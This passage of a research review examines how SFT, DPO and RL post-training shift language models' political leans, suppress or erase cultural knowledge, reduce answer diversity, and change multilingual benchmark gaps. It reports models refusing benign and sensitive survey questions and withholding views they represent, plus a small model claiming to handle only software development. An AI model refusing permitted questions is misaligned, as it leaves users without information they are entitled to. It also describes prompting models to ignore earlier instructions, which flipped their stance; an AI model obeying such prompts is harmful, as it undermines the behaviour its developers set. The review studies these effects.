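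Poor model performance in some languages could explain some of this. A model that works poorly in Sango may rate opposing statements similarly, which pulls the score towards zero and looks like sympathy for Russia. But that can't plausibly explain the difference between Swedish and Mandarin, or the pattern among aid donors, most of which have well-resourced languages. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may be responsible. The study tested only finished models and didn't trace the differences to any training text, so they could also come from ordinary journalism, or from post-training that works better in some languages than in others.

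### Deeper leans and new ones

Post-training amplified a slight lean against China in Mistral, LLaMA, Gemma and Yi. It gave Qwen a new preference for China, shifted Baichuan just enough to reverse its lean, and nearly removed GLM's lean.

Post-training may amplify a model's lean simply by making the model more decisive, without teaching it anything new about China. Multiplying every log-odds score by four, for example, would turn a lean of −0.25 into −1.0, which is almost exactly what happened to Gemma. But this kind of multiplication can't turn Qwen's −0.15 into +2.91, because it doesn't change a score's sign. Even if Qwen's true starting score was slightly above zero, as the margin of error allows, it would have had to grow more than seventyfold. So post-training probably gave Qwen a new preference, though nobody outside Alibaba, its developer, knows whether this was deliberate.

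The claim that post-training created a new preference assumes that the base model was neutral. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that it may have had views that their questions didn't bring out. Mistral's base version gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.04%, so we can learn very little from its starting score. The other base models nearly always chose one of the letters, but that doesn't mean they understood the dispute. The evidence for neutrality would be much stronger if a base model correctly answered a control question with a clear answer, such as which country shot down the aircraft, and still split evenly on who was justified.

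Comparing all 28 country pairs before and after post-training would help distinguish greater decisiveness from new opinions. If a model had only become more decisive, its preferences would all grow by a similar factor and keep the same order, whereas new opinions would change the order.

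## Experiments on which training stage sets or hides values

Bhatia and colleagues tested model copies they had saved during training to find out which step of post-training changes a model's answers. Each copy answered each of 550 questions five times. The questions came from the PRISM dataset and called for a judgement, with 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and averaging these estimates gave the share of each stance at that point in training. The researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

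### The stance that SFT sets

Four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families went through SFT on one of two popular English datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a language model generated. The table shows how the smallest Llama model's answers about immigration changed.

| SFT data | Most common stance in the data, all topics | Change in the model's answers on immigration |
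|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Neutral (72.3%) | Neutral share up 38 points |
| Alpaca | Supportive (67%) | Supportive share up 15 points, neutral share up 1 |

With WildChat, the neutral share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach opinions. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to hedge on such questions, so a developer who uses WildChat to teach a model to follow instructions also copies the tendency of another company's model to avoid taking sides. If SFT data has this much influence, it is less surprising that post-training moved the models in *Whose Norms?* in different directions.

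Both versions started from the same base model, so pretraining can't explain the difference between them. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT within either result, which Bhatia and colleagues leave to future work. Part of the early jump could come from a model learning to answer at all, which would reveal a stance it already had. The experiment shows when a model's stance changes but not whose views it moves towards, because the researchers didn't compare the stances with any country's survey answers.

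### Why later training often reinforces it

The next step was preference tuning on two widely used datasets. The table gives the largest percentage-point change in the share of any stance after training on one of them, UltraFeedback. PPO is a form of RLHF, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point.

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
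| PPO | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| DPO | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| SimPO | 11 | 18 | 27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. Most are small, but 27 points is more than two thirds of the 38-point rise that SFT produced.

They attribute the small changes to the training data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same side and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration, preferring one teaches the model little about immigration. To test this, they generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side or the other. For Llama 3 3B on immigration, DPO strongly increased support when supporting answers were preferred, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when opposing answers were preferred. SimPO increased support by 15 points. PPO changed it by at most 2 points, though weakening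 the penalty for moving away from the starting model allowed larger changes.

The DPO formula helps explain why a model's starting stance matters so much. Suppose that a model chooses between answers A and B, and that a share $q$ of the training examples favours A. If training runs until it can improve no further, the log-odds of choosing A are

$$\text{SFT: } \ln\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \text{starting log-odds}+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

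SFT on balanced data brings a model that chose A 90% of the time down to 50%, while DPO on balanced data leaves it at 90%. If 60% of the comparisons favour A and $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, DPO multiplies the odds of A by about 58, raising the model's rate of choosing A from 90% to 99.8%. Real training usually stops earlier and involves more than two possible answers, so these figures are only a guide to the direction of the effect.

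Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on real models in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They collected American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and built 11 datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They then trained three base models with SFT, either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO, or both. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question.

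On questions covered by the training data, all five sequences of training steps made the models more lopsided than the data. Liu and colleagues call this amplification, but they compare the models with their training data, not with the base models. Comparing them with the base models would have meant little, because those chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. The main score counts only a model's most likely answer, which could exaggerate the effect, since a model that gave the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would score 100% Democratic. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, but it weakened considerably when the models reasoned before answering.

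They also tried to remove a learned political lean, starting from 11 versions of Llama 3.1 that ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of SFT restored balance with a nearly even mix of Republican and Democratic answers. DPO on balanced data left each version near its starting point, as the formula predicts, and the most extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore balance with any mix, since GRPO has nothing to compare when a model gives the same answer every time.

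A lean can also spread between models. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leans answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including one of school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up their teachers' leans in every combination tested, even though the training data contained no opinion questions. Developers now take much of their SFT data from other models, so a few companies' choices could plausibly spread this way. But the experiment trained only one generation of smaller models, so it can't show whether the lean would keep growing. It also compared American groups rather than countries.

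### Missing and withheld views

If a model refuses to say what Jordanians think about divorce, it may have never learned their view or have lost it, or it may still represent the view but have learned not to answer. *ScopeBench* (2026) draws a similar distinction. When its researchers asked about social norms, Haiku, a small Anthropic model, often replied that it was designed only for software development, which doesn't show how much it had learned about those norms. The cause of a refusal can be hard to identify even by examining a model's internals, because *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals due to safety training share an internal component before they diverge.

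Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, searched for withheld views in 26 models. They used 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index and covered 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Their accuracy score for an answer is

$$1-\frac{|\hat{y}-y_{\text{human}}|}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y_{\text{human}}$ is the country's average answer, and $y_{\max}$ and $y_{\min}$ are the ends of the scale. If Jordanians average 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 4 and a model answers 2, it scores 0.67. This is a generous measure, because guessing the exact midpoint of the scale never scores below 0.5. It also ignores disagreement within a country.

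The paper's second measure, the safety tax, is the refusal rate on 29 sensitive questions minus the rate on 47 benign ones. The sensitive questions cover topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and the role of women, while the benign ones cover topics such as the importance of family. Models that had completed post-training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones, a safety tax of 11.5 percentage points. The tax didn't consistently rise or fall with model size.

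The clearest evidence on training stages comes from OLMo-32B, an open model whose developers published a version after each stage. The table shows its results when the prompt asked it to imagine being from the country in question.

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy of its answers to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
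| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

The refusal rate almost quadrupled after SFT, but accuracy didn't fall, as it should have if the later steps had destroyed the model's knowledge of public opinion. However, the model answered a different set of questions at each stage, so refusing the hardest ones could have raised its average. When Zahraei and colleagues looked only at questions that all four versions of the smaller OLMo-7B had answered, accuracy still rose from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO. The base model's high refusal rate in the table probably reflects a failure to give usable answers rather than caution. Its accuracy was lower than always guessing the midpoint would guarantee.

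Refusals can come from SFT rather than later steps. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis that attributes the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini mainly to SFT.

### How strong the evidence for hidden knowledge is

Even as a model begins to refuse, it gives some probability to the numbers that would answer the question. Zahraei and colleagues rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, if a model gives 98% to a word that opens a refusal, 1.5% to "3" and 0.5% to "4", the rescaled probabilities are 75% and 25%, which imply an average answer of 3.25. On the sensitive questions, these implied answers had an accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers models actually gave. Causal tests also support the idea that some refusals block an answer the model could otherwise give.

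The difference in accuracy is small, equivalent to a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. In one model, reversing the order of the answer options changed the accuracy implied for a question by 0.147 on average, about five times that difference. Zahraei and colleagues therefore use the measure only for groups of questions. Measured by average accuracy, the pattern held in 19 of 23 models. But when they compared the full spread of answers with the survey, refused answers were closer in only 11 of 17 models, and at least that many would be closer by chance about 17% of the time.

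The result was also weaker on a larger set of questions. Three language models rated all 864 questions for sensitivity, and the top quarter, 222 questions, included the original 29. On this larger set, the difference in average accuracy disappeared. Refused answers still matched the spread of survey responses slightly better, but by less than half the margin found on the original 29. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that models withhold views mainly on the few subjects that safety training targets. That may be right, but the result depends on 29 questions the researchers chose, so it needs replication.

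The withheld views may not be specifically local, either. In most models, the answers implied during refusals matched the majority view in the named country only slightly better than they matched majority views in other countries. A model could guess the answers to some questions with almost no local knowledge. Egyptians, for example, average 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10 for whether terrorism is justifiable.

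Of the 29 sensitive questions, 11 fit the pattern of withheld views: models often refused to answer, but the answers they gave were fairly accurate. Another nine, mostly about gender equality, fit the pattern of missing or wrong views, because models answered readily but inaccurately. The remaining nine showed little of either problem. The division by subject is less clear than the researchers suggest. Questions about homosexuality and related subjects averaged 0.58, the same as questions about gender equality, yet the researchers describe answers to the first group as reasonably accurate and answers to the second as poor.

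Some evidence also suggests that post-training removes information. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, pretrained models had different average internal activity for preferred and rejected answers. Post-training increased this difference on standard preference datasets, but reduced or eliminated it on PRISM, whose judges came from many countries. The models were small, and average activity is an indirect measure of what a model can do, but the result suggests that post-training could make a model worse at recognising less common preferences. Zahraei and colleagues also think that models may both withhold some information and lose some.

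GPT-5 shows that post-training need not cause heavy refusal. It refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones, a safety tax of −2.9 points. When asked how an average person in each country would answer the sensitive questions, it scored 0.756, the highest accuracy in the study. OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-5's training to explain why it differs from the other models.

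All these refusal rates depend on an automatic judge. People checked 500 replies that the judge had labelled refusals and found that 27% contained a real answer, often after a disclaimer. Correcting for this lowered the average tax across all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 points, so the finding held. In other languages, a judge can also miss real refusals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, and that an automatic judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. Part of a measured gap between English and Farsi could therefore come from the judge.

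### The gap between Algeria and Palestine

On the sensitive questions that models answered, average accuracy ranged from 0.532 for Algeria to 0.731 for Palestine, a gap of 19.8 points. This gap measures the accuracy of answers, although Zahraei and colleagues present it as an unequal burden of the refusal mechanism. Models refused most often for Palestine, at 35.2%, even though their answers for Palestine were the most accurate. It is therefore plausible that models withhold Palestinian views they encode, while the larger problem for Algerians seems to be that models lack their views or get them wrong.

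The choice of questions may partly explain the gap. A World Values Survey question needed results from only four countries in the region to be included, so different countries may have had different questions. The researchers also didn't report the gap for base models alone, so it is unclear whether post-training widened it.

Switching from English to the local language lowered accuracy by 0.05 on average and made the models distinguish less between countries. When asked about the 14 Arabic-speaking countries, they gave the same answer for all of them on 46.5% of questions in English and 66.5% in Arabic. The human survey answers differed considerably between these countries, so the models may attribute the same view to an Iraqi and a Moroccan who both write in Arabic.

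### Loss of diversity

Post-training also makes a model's answers less varied, which matters for questions about values because they can have several reasonable answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version reasons before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. The table shows how each step changed diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

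| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three steps, so the method alone doesn't determine where diversity disappears. Think's SFT data came from two models, whereas Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct began its SFT from the version of Think that had already lost 62% of its diversity and then recovered some of the loss. Models that skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

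Less variety can be an improvement when a mathematics problem has one correct answer, because a better model should give that answer more consistently. That doesn't justify the 78% loss of diversity in Think's answers to PRISM's questions about values. However, answers can sound alike and still disagree, and Think's answers to these questions continued to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different views or inconsistency.

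Training a model on survey answers from many countries can reduce the variety in its answers instead of restoring it. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) used SFT to train six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then asked the models to answer as particular people, described by country, age, sex, education and other details. Agreement with the real respondents rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but answers differed less between people from different countries. The paper's measure of this difference was 17.5 to 31.2 before training and below 11 afterward, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. Leaving out data from the United States and Australia didn't prevent the loss.

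For example, when asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "somewhat", 26.9% "not very much" and 15.4% "not at all". After SFT, nearly all the models answered "not very much" every time. The agreement score gives partial credit for near misses, so if the remaining 3.9% of respondents trusted such people completely, always answering "not very much" scores 74.3 out of 100. A model that picked answers at random in the same proportions as the respondents would score 72.5. The score is therefore slightly higher for a model that always gives a minority answer than for one that reproduces the full range of opinion.

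Zhang and colleagues tested only SFT, with 20 respondents per country in the training data, so a larger dataset or another method might do better. Developers who train models on local opinions should at least measure diversity as well as agreement.

### What this implies for remedies

If SFT data determines a model's stance, developers should first check which views their examples express and which models wrote them. In these experiments, a second round of SFT on balanced data was the most reliable correction. Adding text in a local language may not be enough, since *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* found that AceGPT, which had extra training on Arabic text, didn't move towards Arab survey answers. Balance can also be fragile. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, models that had stayed neutral through two stages switched sides on 58% of questions when prompted to ignore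 earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer, compared with only 2% for models that had been Republican throughout.

When preference tuning reinforces an existing lean, people from the underserved country need to choose between answers that differ in stance. More of the usual comparisons won't help much. This may take fewer judgements than it seems. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, a simple classifier learned from 500 human judgements and then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs of answers. On one English dataset, DPO with these labels did about as well as DPO with 1,000 to 2,500 human judgements. The classifier relies on differences in the model's internal activity, so it should work best before standard post-training has weakened them.

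Withheld views need a different fix, because more data about Palestinian opinion adds little to a model that already represents it. Developers can change the examples that teach refusal, and users can change the question. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models how an average person from a country would answer, instead of telling them to imagine being that person, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 17.6%. Accuracy on those questions also rose, although the answers reflected less of the disagreement within each country. The answers still hidden behind refusals were less accurate than those the models gave openly, which suggests that the new wording had mostly brought out views the models already represented.

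Whether a model should express a view it has learned is a separate decision. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), Libyans rate homosexuality 1.1 on average. A developer could reasonably want a model to report that figure to a researcher but not to offer the view as its own advice to a gay teenager in Tripoli.

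## Test scores and use by language and country over time

Cumulative advantage would build up over many rounds of training, so testing for it requires scores from successive models on the same questions. The longest public records come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school and professional subjects. Developers have translated it and run it on one model after another.

The translations vary in quality. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used machine translation and warned that it sometimes lost subtle information, which could lower scores, and sometimes left names in English, which could raise them. OpenAI later paid professionals to translate the test into 14 languages, a version known as MMMLU. *Global MMLU* (2024) extends the test to 42 languages. It reuses OpenAI's translations where possible and otherwise starts from Google Translate, with professionals and volunteers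 correcting some of the questions. A language needed only 50 human-translated questions to be included.

### Two years of Claude models

Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's score in 14 languages as a percentage of its English score. Anthropic replaces the figures as new models appear, so figures for older models come from earlier versions of the page. The table gives these percentages for Sonnet, the middle-sized Claude model, in a high-resource, a middle-resource and a low-resource language. Each cell lists Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 in that order.

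| Language | Percentage of English score | Gap to English in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.2 → 97.5 → 98.7 | 3.4 → 2.3 → 1.2 | 1.3 → 1.3 → 1.2 |
| Hindi | 89.3 → 96.7 → 98.5 | 9.4 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.4 → 1.2 |
| Yoruba | 64.9 → 79.7 → 93.6 | 31.0 → 18.5 → 6.0 | 5.6 → 3.8 → 2.0 |

The last two columns require English scores, which the page leaves out. The score for Sonnet 3.5 is 88.3%, from OpenAI's *simple evals*, and the scores for the other two are assumed to be 91% and 93%. The assumptions don't matter much, since any English score between 90% and 95% for Sonnet 5.5 puts its ratio for Yoruba between 1.7 and 2.4.

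Every gap narrowed, in both points and odds. Between the first model and the last, the odds of a correct answer rose about 1.8-fold in English, 2.0-fold in French, 2.9-fold in Hindi and 5-fold in Yoruba. If being ahead brought further gains on this test, English would have gained the most and Yoruba the least. Anthropic's strongest public model, Fable 5.2, now reaches 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba, closer than Opus 4.1 came in Spanish (98.1%).

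Progress was uneven. In the table Anthropic published in October 2025, Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower relative to English than Sonnet 3.7 did in Swahili (87.1%, down from 89.2%) and German (94.7%, down from 96.2%). Small models also lagged for longer. As of June 2026, Anthropic reported only 52.7% in Yoruba for Haiku 4.5, its smallest model at the time, up from 46.1% for Haiku 3.5. Haiku 5.5 then reached 87.0%.

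Anthropic switched from MMMLU to Global-MMLU between Sonnet 4.5 and 5.5, but the switch probably explains little of the improvement. Global-MMLU reuses many of MMMLU's translations. Sonnet 4.5's Swahili score was 91.1% of its English score on the old test, and the figure for its successor, Sonnet 4.6, was 90.8% on the new one.

A change in how long the models reason matters more. Sonnet 3.5 answered without an extended reasoning stage, Sonnet 4.5 had one, and Anthropic ran Sonnet 5.5 at its maximum effort. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores for the same open model at three levels of reasoning effort, which shows how much reasoning alone can change them.

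| Reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b | French | Bengali | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.6% | 71.5% | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 83.3% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| High | 84.6% | 80.9% | 3.7 | 1.3 |

More than half of the gap in points disappeared without further training or new Bengali data. So part of the narrowing in the Claude record could come from models thinking for longer, and a user on a quick, cheap setting may see a larger gap than the published one.

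### When points and odds disagree

OpenAI's reasoning models give a less tidy picture. The table combines the scores by language in the gpt-oss model card with the English scores that OpenAI lists. Each cell gives the gap to English in points, followed by the ratio of odds. (o3 is a larger model from the same generation as o4-mini, so the rows are steps in ability and only partly steps in time.)

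| Model, high effort | English score | French | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.9% | 3.2; 1.29 | 5.8; 1.55 | 6.8; 1.65 |
| o4-mini | 90.3% | 2.9; 1.34 | 4.4; 1.53 | 6.3; 1.77 |
| o3 | 93.3% | 2.7; 1.44 | 3.5; 1.58 | 5.5; 1.93 |

The French, Bengali and Hindi gaps all shrank in points, but in odds the French and Bengali gaps grew and the Hindi gap hardly changed. Someone looking for cumulative advantage could cite the odds figures.

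But flawed questions would produce the same pattern. If translation spoiled 5% of the French questions, a model could only guess at those and would get a quarter of them right. A model otherwise as good in French as in English would then score 83.8% in French at o3-mini's level of English, and 89.9% at o3's. The ratio of odds would rise from 1.28 to 1.57 without any real gap at either point, because the spoiled questions would account for a growing share of the errors as genuine mistakes became rarer in both languages. The actual rise in French, from 1.29 to 1.44, was smaller.

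For Bengali, the same calculation requires 11% of the questions to be spoiled, which seems high for professional translation, so some of that gap is probably real. But if 11% were spoiled, an o3 equally good in both languages would have scored 85.8% in Bengali, and it actually scored 87.8%. The growth in the odds ratios is therefore poor evidence that Bengali speakers were falling further behind.

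GPT-5, which followed o3, changed scores very little. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the version that reasons before answering did slightly worse than o3 in Arabic and four European languages (French, German, Italian and Spanish), and marginally better in eight non-European languages, including Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba.

### Low-resource languages in five recent models

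Averages over many languages can hide the worst cases. In May 2026, Anthropic published Global-MMLU scores for five models, with 12 low-resource languages listed separately. Igbo, which is spoken mainly in south-eastern Nigeria, had the largest gap for three of the five.

| Model | English | Low-resource average | Igbo | Igbo gap in points | Igbo ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.8% | 79.2% | 71.9% | 19.9 | 4.4 |
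| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.4% | 86.2% | 81.3% | 12.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 87.4% | 82.9% | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 the gap fell by 2.1 points, of which half a point came from a decline in English.

The five English scores lie within 2.5 points of each other, while the Igbo scores span more than 17. Part of that spread reflects model size, since Sonnet is smaller than Opus. But Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both leading models with nearly equal English scores, and Gemini scored 6.4 points higher in Igbo. The web holds the same amount of Igbo for every developer, but Google may own text that Anthropic lacks or may have put more work into the language. Opus 4.8's gap could therefore have been smaller despite the shortage of Igbo online.

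Gemini's result also limits how much of the gap translation errors can explain. Igbo isn't among the 14 languages that OpenAI's translators covered, so many of its questions are probably lightly corrected machine translation. Even if translation errors caused all of Gemini's 5-point gap, they would leave about 5 of Opus 4.8's 10 points unexplained. The same reasoning applies to the older Yoruba scores. Fable 5.2 could not have come within 2% of its English score if translators had spoiled many of the Yoruba questions, so most of Sonnet 3.5's 31-point gap must have been real. This reasoning fails if newer models saw the test during training, since its questions and translations are public and seeing them would raise the models' Yoruba scores without making them better at Yoruba.

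Translated tests also favour knowledge that English speakers chose to test, so Anthropic ran two tests with local material. INCLUDE takes its questions from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages, and MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. Opus 4.8 averaged 87.6% on INCLUDE, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 90.7%. On MILU, Gemini's average gap to English was only 1.9 points. Claude's MILU average rose from 90.3% with Opus 4.8 to 92.1% with Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. These results suggest that the narrowing, at least in India's larger languages, extends beyond translated American exam questions. However, Anthropic acknowledges that multiple-choice tests may miss fluency, grammar and cultural awareness.

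### Languages that did not catch up

Some languages lost ground for a time. For OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company worked with outside researchers and speakers of five African languages to build new tests. One of them had about 500 questions in each language, and OpenAI reports these scores for two of the models:

| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Gap to English in points | Ratio of odds |
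|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3% | 93.9% | | |
| Amharic | 6.1% | 42.7% | 74.2 → 51.2 | 63 → 21 |
| Hausa | 26.1% | 58.5% | 54.2 → 35.4 | 12 → 11 |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9% | 37.4% | 53.4 → 56.5 | 11 → 26 |

OpenAI says the full-sized GPT-4o narrowed the gap between these languages and English. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, Amharic gained on English in both points and odds, while Hausa gained in points but barely in odds. Northern Sotho, a South African language, improved by 10 points but fell 3 points further behind English. That 3-point change could be due to chance, but the rise in the odds ratio is too large to be. GPT-3.5 scored 6.1% in Amharic, well below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so it was probably often failing to give a usable answer, and Amharic's true starting gap is hard to know.

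Translation tests are more demanding than multiple-choice ones because the model has to write in the language. The table gives scores out of 1 on the harder sentences in Burkert and colleagues' round-trip translation test, for six of the ten languages in the test's least-resourced group.

| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
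| Tagalog | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Tigrinya | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Fijian | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Quechua | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Average of all ten | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The languages with the lowest scores mostly gained the most. The gap between the best and worst scores narrowed from 0.40 in GPT-5 to 0.24 in GPT-5.5. Numbers of speakers don't predict the gains. Tagalog, with about 80 million speakers, got slightly worse in OpenAI's models, and Kinyarwanda didn't improve, while Fijian, with 350,000 speakers, improved a great deal. If the gains came mainly from users' feedback, one would expect widely spoken languages to tend to gain more. Progress may also have slowed, since GPT-5.4 had already averaged 0.74.

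Round-trip translation can overstate a model's ability. If the model uses the wrong Fijian word for "harbour" but consistently translates that word back as "harbour", the English sentence comes back intact even though the Fijian version would confuse a Fijian reader.

### English scores near the ceiling

Scores in other languages have been catching up with English scores, which have almost stopped rising. OpenAI's o3 scored 93.3% in English in 2025, and a year later GPT-5.4 scored 93.3% on much the same exam. In Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, an independent run of a shorter version of the test, the three best models average between 92.2% and 93.2% across languages. If the answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model would score below 100%, so English scores may have less than 6.7 points left to gain.

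From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the average on Global-MMLU rose only from 93.6% to 94.0%, while the score on AutomationBench, in which a model has to carry out a whole business workflow across many programs, rose from 17.05% to 31.4%. Anthropic breaks neither result down by language, so English could be pulling ahead on harder tasks like these workflows even as an older exam shows the gap closing. A fair test of cumulative advantage would be to translate the instructions and documents of a task that models still mostly fail, then measure the gap between languages as models improve.

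The scores also reflect the combined effect of pretraining and post-training. Post-training might widen the gap a little in every generation, but Yoruba scores would still catch up if better pretraining narrowed it by more. The trend is still evidence against a feedback loop strong enough to outweigh everything that narrows the gap, at least for the kind of knowledge that exams measure.

### From use back to training data

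A weaker feedback loop between use and quality could still be slowing models' improvement in the languages that are behind. This loop requires that conversations in a language, or text that people write in it with a model's help, reach the training data of later models and improve those models in that language.

Developers train on the output of earlier models. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training sources for Fable 5.1, along with public and private datasets and public web pages, some of which its own crawler collects. The model's knowledge runs to June 2026. By that summer, text that AI had written or edited was about twice as common on English-only web pages as on pages without English. Model output can therefore reach later models through the web, and relatively more of it does so in English. It is unclear whether this helps English, because more machine-written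 text could just as easily lower the quality of the data collected.

It is harder to establish that users' conversations make later models better in the users' own language. The clearest case so far is the open Tülu 2 dataset, which took most of its non-English examples from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Anthropic's list of sources doesn't mention conversations with users, although "private datasets" could include them. The system card says that the company hires workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers and test for safety, but it doesn't give their languages. If the company hires these workers in proportion to traffic in each language, more use of a language would still lead to more human feedback in that language, even if no user's conversation enters the training data.

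Experiments support the last step, in which new data in a language improves performance in that language most. When Dobler and colleagues trained models on problems in Swahili, accuracy in Swahili rose almost twice as much as it did after training in English. But those problems were generated automatically and had checkable answers. Ratings from ordinary users are noisier, so training on them may improve accuracy less.

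The first step, in which better answers attract more users, is plausible but hard to isolate, because speakers of the languages that models handle worst often have less money and slower internet connections.

### Telling use apart from quality

Differences in income, access to electricity, price and schooling would be enough to widen the gap in use between countries, so a widening gap is not by itself evidence about the model's quality.

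Figures by country are also a poor substitute for figures by language. A Nigerian who asks for help in English adds to Nigeria's total but supplies English text. Use could therefore spread quickly across Africa and still leave developers with few conversations in Hausa or Igbo. This is more likely the better a country's educated minority writes English. Testing the loop requires data on which language people chose as well as where they live.

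Income and language can also reinforce each other. In French, Haiku 5.5, the smaller and cheaper model, scores 97.7% of its English result, and Fable 5.2 scores 99.6% of its own. In Yoruba the figures are 87.0% and 98.5%. Someone who can afford only the smaller model therefore loses about an extra 2% in French and 12% in Yoruba, beyond the gap between the two models in English. The gap that people experience could grow if poorer users stay on small models, even though each new model performs more evenly across languages than the one before it.

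A developer could use the recent jumps in test scores to separate these causes. Haiku's score in Yoruba went from 53% of its English result to 87% in one generation, while in French it moved by only 2 points. Income and internet access in south-western Nigeria did not change suddenly when the new model came out. The developer could look at bilingual users who already had accounts and measure the share of their messages in Yoruba in the months before and after the switch, with French speakers in West Africa as a comparison group. If the share rose only among Yoruba speakers, better answers would be driving use. If it stayed flat, either Yoruba speakers hadn't noticed the improvement or poor answers were never the reason they wrote in English. The developer could then check whether its next model had more Yoruba conversations or judgements to learn from.

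## Case reports from national and regional model programmes

A government can pay for a sovereign model if foreign companies serve its people's language badly, but this is often not the main reason to build one. Gordon (2026), in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice*, reports that Europeans mostly want to keep personal data at home, that governments in the Middle East and much of Asia hope for a profitable local industry, and that smaller economies fear a foreign supplier cutting them off. A model could meet any of these aims and still be worse than ChatGPT at the local language, or express much the same opinions as ChatGPT does.

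### Who builds what

Some of these programmes are very large. By July 2026 the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission had chosen to support 20 proposals, 12 of them for large language models, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reports that two more models came out in early November. Chariot-1 followed later that month. South Korea's government sponsors a competition between companies to build the best homegrown model.

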